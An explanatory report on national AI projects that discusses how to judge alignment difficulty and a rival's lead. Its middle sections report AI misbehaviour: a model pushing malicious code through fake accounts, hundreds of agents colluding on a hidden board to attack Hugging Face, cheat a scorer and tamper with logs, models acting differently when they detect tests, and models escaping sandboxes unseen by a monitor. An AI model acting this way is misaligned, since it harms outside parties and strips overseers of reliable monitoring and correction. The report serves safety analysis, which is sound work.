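# How a national AI project would respond if alignment proves harder than expected or a rival programme advances faster

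## What a national AI project is and what it assumes

A national AI project is a programme in which a government directs the development of the most capable AI in a single organisation or a tightly controlled group. Its advocates usually justify it by arguing that a rival programme, run by another state, might otherwise develop such AI first. The people in charge would have to stay ahead of that rival and also make their own systems safe, so they would be betting that their lead leaves enough time for the safety work. They could lose that bet if the safety work is harder than they expected or the rival is closer.

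Nobody has shown publicly that such a project exists. Most proposals concern the United States, with China as the rival, which is why American statutes and agencies come up often in the debate.

### Alignment, loss of control, automated research and lead

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when nobody can check its work. Developers train a model on data and feedback rather than programming its behaviour line by line, so it can do well in every test and still have learned something other than what they wanted. Nobody knows how hard the problem is for systems more capable than people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the AI company Anthropic's view that the difficulty could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible".

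Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard it as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds expert humans at nearly all intellectual work. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt. A project can have reason to worry even if it doesn't fully share their view. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that engineers normally learn from failures, but they may not get a second attempt after losing control of a system more powerful than its makers.

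Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, which can speed up the development of later AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages have arguably begun, because so much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

A project's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the project's present capability. If AI systems do the research, a laboratory with a nine-month lead may make several years of ordinary progress in that time. A rival can end the lead immediately by stealing the weights of the project's best model, which are the numbers that make up the trained system.

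### Three ways to set one up

The most direct form is nationalisation, in which the state takes over the leading AI companies and merges their researchers and computers into one public body. A US president would probably need Congress's approval to do this. Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress.

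In a public-private partnership, the companies keep their owners and much of their management, while the government provides money and protection and shares in the decisions. The US government has recently become used to doing this by taking stakes in companies, and it now owns stakes in 40. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes these stakes as bids for control, unlike earlier bailouts, which were rescues.

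The remaining form comes close to nationalisation without changing who owns the companies. The government places contracts with the companies it wants and controls who gets the computing power to train large models. The relevant statute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defence. In Hastings-Woodhouse's sketch, the president first obliges companies to accept contracts for the project, then uses the Act's power over the distribution of materials and services to steer the necessary computing resources to it, so that nobody outside the project can train a frontier model.

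Lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates the powers in the Act's first title by how firmly practice supports them. The government regularly uses its power to make a company fill a defence order before its other orders. Two other powers are much broader, and courts have hardly tested them. One obliges a company to accept a contract it does not want. The other lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and have barely used it since, although the Trump and Biden administrations both redirected medical supplies under the Act during the coronavirus pandemic.

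The hardest question is whether the government can make a company produce something it does not already sell. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have said that it can. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to grant this power clearly, and did not. The regulations tend to support Baker's view, since by default a company may refuse an order for an item it does not supply. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine also tends to support it, since under that doctrine judges distrust claims of vast authority based on vague wording.

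By this reasoning, a national project could obtain computing power more easily than a new AI system, because chips and data centres already exist and the allocation clause is very broad. An order to build a new, more capable system looks much more like a demand for a new product. Even a valid order would bind only the company, and its researchers could resign.

One dispute nearly tested the question. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. By that Friday, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the idea and turned to formally designating the company a supply chain risk and banning it government-wide. The threat therefore produced no ruling on how far the Act extends. Rozenshtein doubts that a ruling would matter much in practice,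 because a credible threat may be enough to change a company's behaviour.

The powers also lapse unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the expiry date of most of the Act, including the title with the compulsion powers. The president announced plans on 8 October to spend up to $150 million under a different title of the Act, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). That spending does not show whether the compulsion powers are still in force, and a project that meant to rely on them would have to find out first.

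### How near governments have come

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known official call for a national AI project. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable people. The name refers to the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, but the Commission proposed milder measures than nationalisation. It recommended long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest priority rating for their supplies under the Defense Production Act's rules. The Commission's advice is not binding, and Congress has not set up the programme.

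A year later, on 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which in some respects looks like an answer to that call. Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* reports that the Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers, federal scientific data and agencies' research programmes in one secure platform. The platform is meant to train foundation models, the large general models on which other AI tools run, and to deploy AI agents. The article compares the mission's scale and urgency to those of the Manhattan Project, but the mission has a different purpose. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents it as AI for science, a way for 15 federal agencies to work with industry, universities and the national laboratories on hard research problems. The mission gives the government computers and some experience of running a large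 AI programme, but does not put it in charge of the most capable models, which private companies still build.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is less of a national project than its name suggests. It is a task force on AI in general. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* notes that the new term keeps the old legal definition for now. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force's job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead and to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Clayton leads it with three other senior officials, and it reports to the president and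 his chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the day after the announcement that Trump had not said what powers it would have. Clayton has spoken of reviewing current law and exploring what Congress might do. A body with those tasks could help prepare for a national project, but coordinating agencies and consulting companies falls short of directing anyone's research.

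Outside these initiatives, the US government has gained a good deal of influence over companies that it does not run. It is a large customer, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) records agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified military networks. It can also take a model away from the public. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. By October the government had a framework, still unpublished, that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls de facto licensing of AI models. With this influence, it could assemble a national project faster than a government starting from nothing. So far, though, the companies still compete with one another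 and decide for themselves what to build.

Less is publicly known about China. In 2017 its State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and officials support the industry with money and planning. But as in America, the leading models come from companies, such as Alibaba and Moonshot. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, an American project might provoke the race it was meant to win. But they are judging China's present intentions, and the state has enough control over its companies that it could change course quickly.

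### Aschenbrenner's case for a project

The fullest argument for a national project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to be able to do AI research by about 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies working to improve themselves might then make a decade of progress in a year or less and reach superintelligence. He argued that whoever had it first would hold a decisive military advantage, and that private laboratories guarded their secrets so poorly that China could easily steal them. He concluded that the US government should step in and would do so by 2027 or 2028, probably through a relationship like the Pentagon's with its large contractors.

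Much of this case's appeal comes from its argument about safety. Aschenbrenner accepts that the passage to superintelligence is dangerous and that alignment is unsolved. He argues that a healthy lead would help because the leader could use part of it to work on alignment. Suppose a project is two years ahead and finds that it cannot trust its newest system. It can hold that system back for six months, work on alignment, and still be a year and a half ahead if the rival keeps to its pace. A project with a two-month lead would fall behind if it paused that long. On this view, moving fast early makes room for caution later, so people who care about safety should want their own side to hurry.

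On taking charge of the task force, Clayton said, "The risk of not being first is high." The safety argument for being first also requires the leader to give up some of its advantage, which the remark leaves out.

Security may be the strongest part of the case. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. This supports government protection, which a state can provide without owning or merging the laboratories. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility, but their proposals are for securing companies.

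Barnett and Scher built one of their scenarios on Aschenbrenner's account and a similar one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but they reach the opposite verdict. They judge the danger of loss of control to be as high under a US national project as it would be if companies carried on with light regulation. They rate the project better on misuse, because fewer people would have access to the models, and worse on the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are the two critics' judgements, not measurements. The disagreement is over whether the project would use its position to do the safety work, without which centralising development does nothing for alignment.

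### What has to be true for the bet to pay

Aschenbrenner's argument needs five things to hold.

1. The lead is real. Leaders have to know how far behind the rival is, and AI capability is much harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues observe. Barnett and Scher still list the measurement of the American lead among their open research questions.

2. The lead lasts. What counts is the margin on the day the project meets a system it cannot trust, which may come years after the government took its decision to race. Automated research could have widened the gap by then, or let the rival close it.

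3. Alignment can be solved within the lead. Six extra months help if the problem needs five. If it needs ten years, or an idea nobody has had, no plausible lead covers it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a project to keep reassessing how hard alignment is, and to keep open the option of giving up the race.

4. The rival neither steals the work nor sabotages it. Theft hands the rival the project's progress without the project's delays, and an attack on data centres or power supplies could stop the safety research along with everything else.

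5. Leaders will spend the lead on safety when their own staff ask them to. The cost of a pause is visible and immediate, while the danger it averts may rest on ambiguous test results. The request will also reach people who took on the project in order to win.

A project needs all five assumptions to hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all held would be about one in three. But they are not independent, and one failing can make others more likely to fail. For example, news that the rival has caught up shortens the time available for alignment and makes leaders less willing to use the remaining time for it.

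## How to tell whether alignment is harder than expected

A project that is counting on solving alignment before its rivals catch up needs to notice early if the problem is harder than planned. Nobody can measure the difficulty directly, so staff have to extrapolate to future systems from how current models behave, whether fixes last and how much of a model's behaviour they can still check. The evidence from 2026 is fairly encouraging about how models behave in tests, but much less encouraging about whether those tests can be trusted.

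### What a project should expect to see

The range "very easy to impossible" comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which divides it into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. One such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large and focused research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so they must not build one.

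Anthropic did not attach measurements to these scenarios, but each implies something about what a project would observe as its models improve.

| What to watch | If alignment is easy | If it is hard but solvable | If it is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures | Shrink with each model, without much special effort | Shrink after hard work, while new kinds appear | May also shrink, until models are very capable |
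| Fixes | Hold in situations nobody trained for | Some hold and some only hide the behaviour | Increasingly teach models what testers look for |
| The safety case, a structured argument that risk is acceptably low | Gets easier to write | Needs more evidence for each new model | Depends more and more on things nobody can check |
| Safety research | Keeps up with capability | Keeps up if the project moves people and computers to it | Falls behind whatever the project spends |

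Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios for alignment might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so a project may be unable to tell them apart for years. It can learn fairly early that alignment is not easy, because fixes fail and new problems appear. Good results are much weaker evidence, since the project would see many of them whether alignment was easy or extremely hard.

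### Known failures have shrunk, though unevenly

Developers can often make a known failure much rarer. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its rate of destructive actions was 0.8 per cent, down from 25 per cent two generations earlier, according to *Overview*, an online guide to the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests). Anthropic still thought this model posed more alignment risk than any before it, because a more capable model does more damage when it misbehaves. If failures become thirty times rarer but each does a hundred times the harm, expected harm roughly triples.

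The improvement did not continue smoothly either. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave the later Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. This did no real-world harm.

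By November, Anthropic had much better results from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. Mythos 5 had done so in 39 per cent, and Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, in 3.3 per cent. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

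If iterative fixing works, a project would hope to see a fall like this one, from 39 to 3 per cent within months. But Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have learned to behave better or recognised that they were being tested.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

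A much larger failure happened in July 2026 at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. Some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

OpenAI let investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the scoring worked, more than stealing the answers. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the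 scorer accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. METR found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to hide from people.

Developers have known for years that models exploit flaws in how they are graded. An optimist can say that this was the same failure on a larger scale, and that the exercises encouraged it, since agents were told to hack and METR estimated that some 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken in the intended way. Better exercises and tighter isolation would then prevent much of the problem. A pessimist will point out that the agents could do serious harm without hostility towards anyone, just by pursuing a good score, and that hundreds of them cooperated to get one although their developer had never intended them to communicate.

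Knowing the motive helps a project choose a repair and judge whether it worked. If score-seeking caused the break-in, a successful repair should reduce cheating in all kinds of tasks, including those that don't look like hacking tests. If cheating falls only in exercises like the ones that went wrong, the tendency to seek a high score probably remains.

### Evaluation awareness makes a clean test worth less

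Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated. This is not misconduct, because a model can suspect a test and still act exactly as it would anywhere else. A project needs to know whether the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

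Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to look for cases in which a model treated a situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. It found such cases in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card has little or no information on in which direction, or by how much, the choices changed. Without this information, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

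A small experiment suggests that good test results may need to be discounted heavily when a model can recognise the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, on a task with a tempting shortcut built in. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an added sentence told it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a few days and used a single environment, and the paper describes it as very tentative. The paper also reports that Fable 5.2 cheated far less than Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of such traps, yet seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often. That is roughly what one would expect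 from a fix that worked best where the model could recognise the trap.

Bayes' rule shows how much reassurance this takes away. Suppose a project starts with a 50 per cent chance that alignment is hard, and suppose for simplicity that its current model is misaligned if alignment is hard and aligned if it is not. The project runs a test that an aligned model passes 95 per cent of the time and a misaligned one 20 per cent of the time. The model passes. The chance that alignment is hard is now

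(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent.

Now let the misaligned model recognise tests, so that it passes 80 per cent of the time. The same clean result gives

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46 per cent.

The test has barely changed the estimate. More tests would help only if a misaligned model's chances of passing them were independent, and even then the project would need about nine passes in a row to bring the estimate back down to 17 per cent. In practice, a model that detects one test will probably detect similar ones, so the ninth pass may add almost no evidence.

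A failed test keeps most of its value as evidence even when the model can recognise tests. A failure then raises the estimate from 50 to 80 per cent, compared with 94 per cent in the original case. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by experiment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They re-created AISI's July exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning treats the setting as a simulation. A project should be especially wary of staff who dismiss a model's failures on the grounds that it knew it was being tested, but accept its passes at face value.

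### Whether anyone can write the safety case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a safety case for the most capable models of the time. It uses eight claims to reach an overall level of risk. One of the most important is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of how these models were trained, and the alignment tests. Each argument alone supports no more than "unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all fail for the same reason, and evaluation awareness could weaken both the tests and the good record of earlier models. The report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

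In 2026 a developer could still write a safety case, but its conclusion was less reassuring than before. In April Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview very low, though higher than for previous models. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the alignment risk low instead of very low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The change is small, but it should worry a project because the incidents came as a surprise, and a developer that understood its models well should not need such incidents to revise its estimate.

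Outside readers have mostly accepted the ratings but doubted how Anthropic reached them. Anthropic says two review teams endorsed the risk level in an earlier pilot report but questioned some of its arguments and evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of the November models is low, but describes the method as gathering a lot of data, then going by "vibes". If a company's safety case ultimately depends on that kind of judgement, a national project's probably will too, and the project will have fewer outsiders to challenge it.

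A safety case can also allow for some misalignment and rely on monitoring to catch it before it does harm. The monitor is often a second AI model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and predicted that the foundations of human oversight of AI would erode unless somebody intervened. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

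Part of the change is that models can do more without writing their reasoning down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, explains that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads the reasoning has nothing to read in such cases. Recent models can also leave particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

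AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected version, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded undetected, against under 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes happened in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release model without safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. These figures measure what the model can do when instructed, whereas Anthropic's 3.1 per cent measures what it tends to do unasked. A project needs both measures, because it can't rely on good tendencies alone unless it is sure of them.

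### Whether safety research keeps pace

Safety research can fall behind even when no single result looks bad. In April Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its work on reducing risk to keep risk low, and that it saw an achievable way to do so. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It considered these errors tolerable at that level of capability but said that such standards would not be good enough for more capable models.

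Safety work has to keep pace with capabilities research, which is getting faster. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. At twice the speed, a project that had planned on two years of safety work before reaching a dangerous capability would have only one year. It could still finish that work in time if AI sped it up just as much.

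That is most plausible where people can define and measure a failure, because AI agents can then cheaply try many repairs and keep the ones that improve the score.

Someone still has to decide which failures to measure and which lines of research to pursue. These decisions are harder to hand over to AI because there is no quick way to score them, and even experts may disagree.

A project could therefore automate the measurable part of alignment and report excellent progress, while the harder part advances only as fast as the few people able to judge it can work. To detect this, managers would have to track the two parts separately. They could count the unsolved problems that have no agreed measure, and record how long a new proposal waits for an expert to read it. If they hope to let a model do the reading, they can first give it pairs of proposals and compare its choices with the experts'.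 A trial of only 100 pairs would tell them little, because guessing would get about 50 right, with a standard error of five, so a model that scored 60 might be little better than guessing.

### Why the answer may come late

The case for fixing problems as they appear is that engineering usually advances this way and that the approach now has a record of working. Anthropic argued in 2023 that methods for finding and reducing safety problems would be very hard to plan in advance and would have to be developed through repeated trials on real, large models. The fall in sandbox violations gives this some support. Each generation of models can also help researchers study the next. If difficulty rises gradually, a project whose fixes keep ahead of it may never meet a problem it can't solve.

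Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, do not think this will be enough. There may be no second attempt, so the methods would have to work the first time on a system that could prevent its own correction, and every earlier success would have come from systems that could not. On this view, one should expect the rate of known failures to fall whether the methods are about to stop working or never will.

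The two sides can therefore reasonably keep disagreeing about the same sandbox results, because nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the matter. A project can partly make up for this in three ways. It can test whether a fix made on one model carries over to a more capable one without further work. It can plant tests in ordinary use, where the model is less likely to detect them. Before training each model, it can also write down how often it expects particular failures and how well it expects its monitors to perform. If the results are repeatedly worse than forecast, alignment is harder than the project thought, whatever the absolute numbers.

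More capable models also make the records harder to interpret. In the Hugging Face case, 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and there was so much text that they relied on other OpenAI models to read it. METR describes one of these models reporting an agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A project with more agents at work would depend even more on AI to check whether its own AI could be trusted.

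A national project still has to decide how to act on an estimate like 46 per cent. *Core views on AI safety* argues that developers should assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not. That is the right rule for a national project, mainly because wrongly proceeding could do far more harm than wrongly delaying. If losing control would be twenty times as bad as the delay needed for more safety work, delay is the better choice whenever the chance of losing control is above one in twenty. If a misaligned system at that stage would mean losing control, even the 17 per cent left by the better test is far too high.

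Leaders who fear the rival more will use different figures. If they think a delay would be half as bad as losing control, they will go ahead at 46 per cent. They may also object that nobody can prove a model safe, so a strict burden of proof amounts to a ban. The objection has some force, and a sensible project would require less evidence of safety before studying a model in isolation than before letting it run the research that produces its successor. But the project should decide in advance how much evidence each step requires, and choose carefully who inside the project estimates the risk. If it waits for an ambiguous result before deciding how much doubt is acceptable, the people who want to continue will accept about as much doubt as the result leaves.

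## How to tell how close a rival programme is

A project can wait longer for better evidence about alignment if its rival is further behind. To estimate the gap, analysts can compare the models that each side releases, ask independent testers to examine them, count chips and researchers, and rely on espionage for the rest. Each method misses something. In late 2026 most public estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. A project that needs six months for safety work would act very differently with a three-month lead than with a nine-month lead.

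### Comparing released models

The most recent comparison is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took the score of each open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on an index that puts models from different years on one scale, then looked up when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

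The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grew over the next 29 days because, on this measure, a model falls a day further behind every day until someone releases a better one. Anyone who wants to make the rival look close or distant can therefore choose a date that does so. Comparing lags at release avoids this problem. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. Three points are too few to establish a trend, but they give an American project no reason to expect its lead to grow.

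The open-weight lag is also only an approximation of the Chinese lag. Some open-weight models are American, the best of which, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, and the comparison leaves out Chinese models whose weights are private. Alibaba keeps its top "Max" models closed, including Qwen4-Max, and promotes them as rivals to the leading American models. If Qwen4-Max matches those models, China is less than 93 days behind. But a company's claims about its own models are weak evidence, so a project should wait for outside tests before shortening its estimate.

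A gap averaged over many months is a steadier measure than the gap on any single date. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to use. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. Percentage gaps tend to shrink as models approach full marks on a test. If one model answers 97 questions in 100 correctly and another answers 94, they are only 3 points apart, but the second makes twice as many mistakes.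 It might need a month or a year to catch up.

### What independent tests add

Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, because the questions circulate online. Keeping the questions private avoids this problem. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models roughly four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Training on test questions could explain much of that difference, but the private tests may also happen to measure skills in which open models are weaker.

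The lag also varies by skill. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model for hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. For a project that fears theft or sabotage, this figure should matter more than the general average.

Testers can also underrate a model by failing to elicit its best performance. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) pointed out that when Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's in December, it ran its own in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. An American laboratory testing a Chinese model will find it hard to avoid the same bias.

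Informed estimates fall in the middle of these results. In September, Volz and Metz (2026) reported in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead. Two months later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lead could be up to nine months, for reasons that included American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one.

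### Chips, electricity and people

Chips and power supplies give earlier warning than comparisons of finished models, since a developer has to obtain them before it can train anything, and large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Volz and Metz call chips the one undeniable advantage the United States has. A move by China to shift its best chips from competing companies into one programme would be among the strongest signs of a national project. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* found no concerted move of this kind.

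Better algorithms make these counts a weaker guide. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Even a developer racing at full speed might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations.

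A training run of that size does not need an enormous site. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so about 29,000 of them could do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. With cooling, they would draw some 40 megawatts, while the largest AI data centres draw hundreds. If the rival made its algorithms three times as efficient, it could get the same result with fewer than 10,000 chips. An intelligence service that watched only the biggest sites could miss the run.

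Some readers took the disclosure to mean that chip monitoring no longer works. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that computers too small for anyone to monitor might already be enough for dangerous models. A reply noted that Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more computing power. Kaplan also thinks computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. A rival's total stock of chips therefore still limits how fast it can do research, but is a poor predictor of how good its next model will be.

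A national project could misjudge a rival's progress even if it saw the rival's secret training records. Developers track pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, while Kaplan gives them capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, so a spy who saw only the loss would have wrongly ranked it first.

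Talent is even harder to count. Analysts can follow where well-known researchers work and when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and told Stalin that the United States must be working on a bomb. A halt in publishing is a weaker clue in AI, where leading companies already keep much of their research private. Analysts would also need to watch the staff of more than one famous laboratory. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. As AI agents do more of the research, the number of researchers will also become a less reliable measure of how much work is being done.

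### Secret systems and stolen weights

A laboratory's best model is usually better than the best one it sells. Kaplan's figures include three models that Anthropic had not released. One from September scored 181.8 on the company's capability index and one from November scored 186.3, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A Chinese analyst who measured China's lag against Fable 5.2 would therefore have underestimated it. Americans face the same problem with Chinese models, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Comparing released models gives about the right answer if both sides hold their models back for equally long, but if only the rival does so, the project will overestimate its lead.

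Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does, how they divide their computing power and how well people oversee their AI agents. These figures would help the public and a company's own government, but a state running a secret programme would have no reason to publish them.

A rival can catch up through theft even when other measures show that it is far behind. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the next month. Its scientists had copied the American plutonium design with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project. The CIA's error had several causes, but analysts who extrapolate only from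 a rival's own work will miss the progress it makes through theft.

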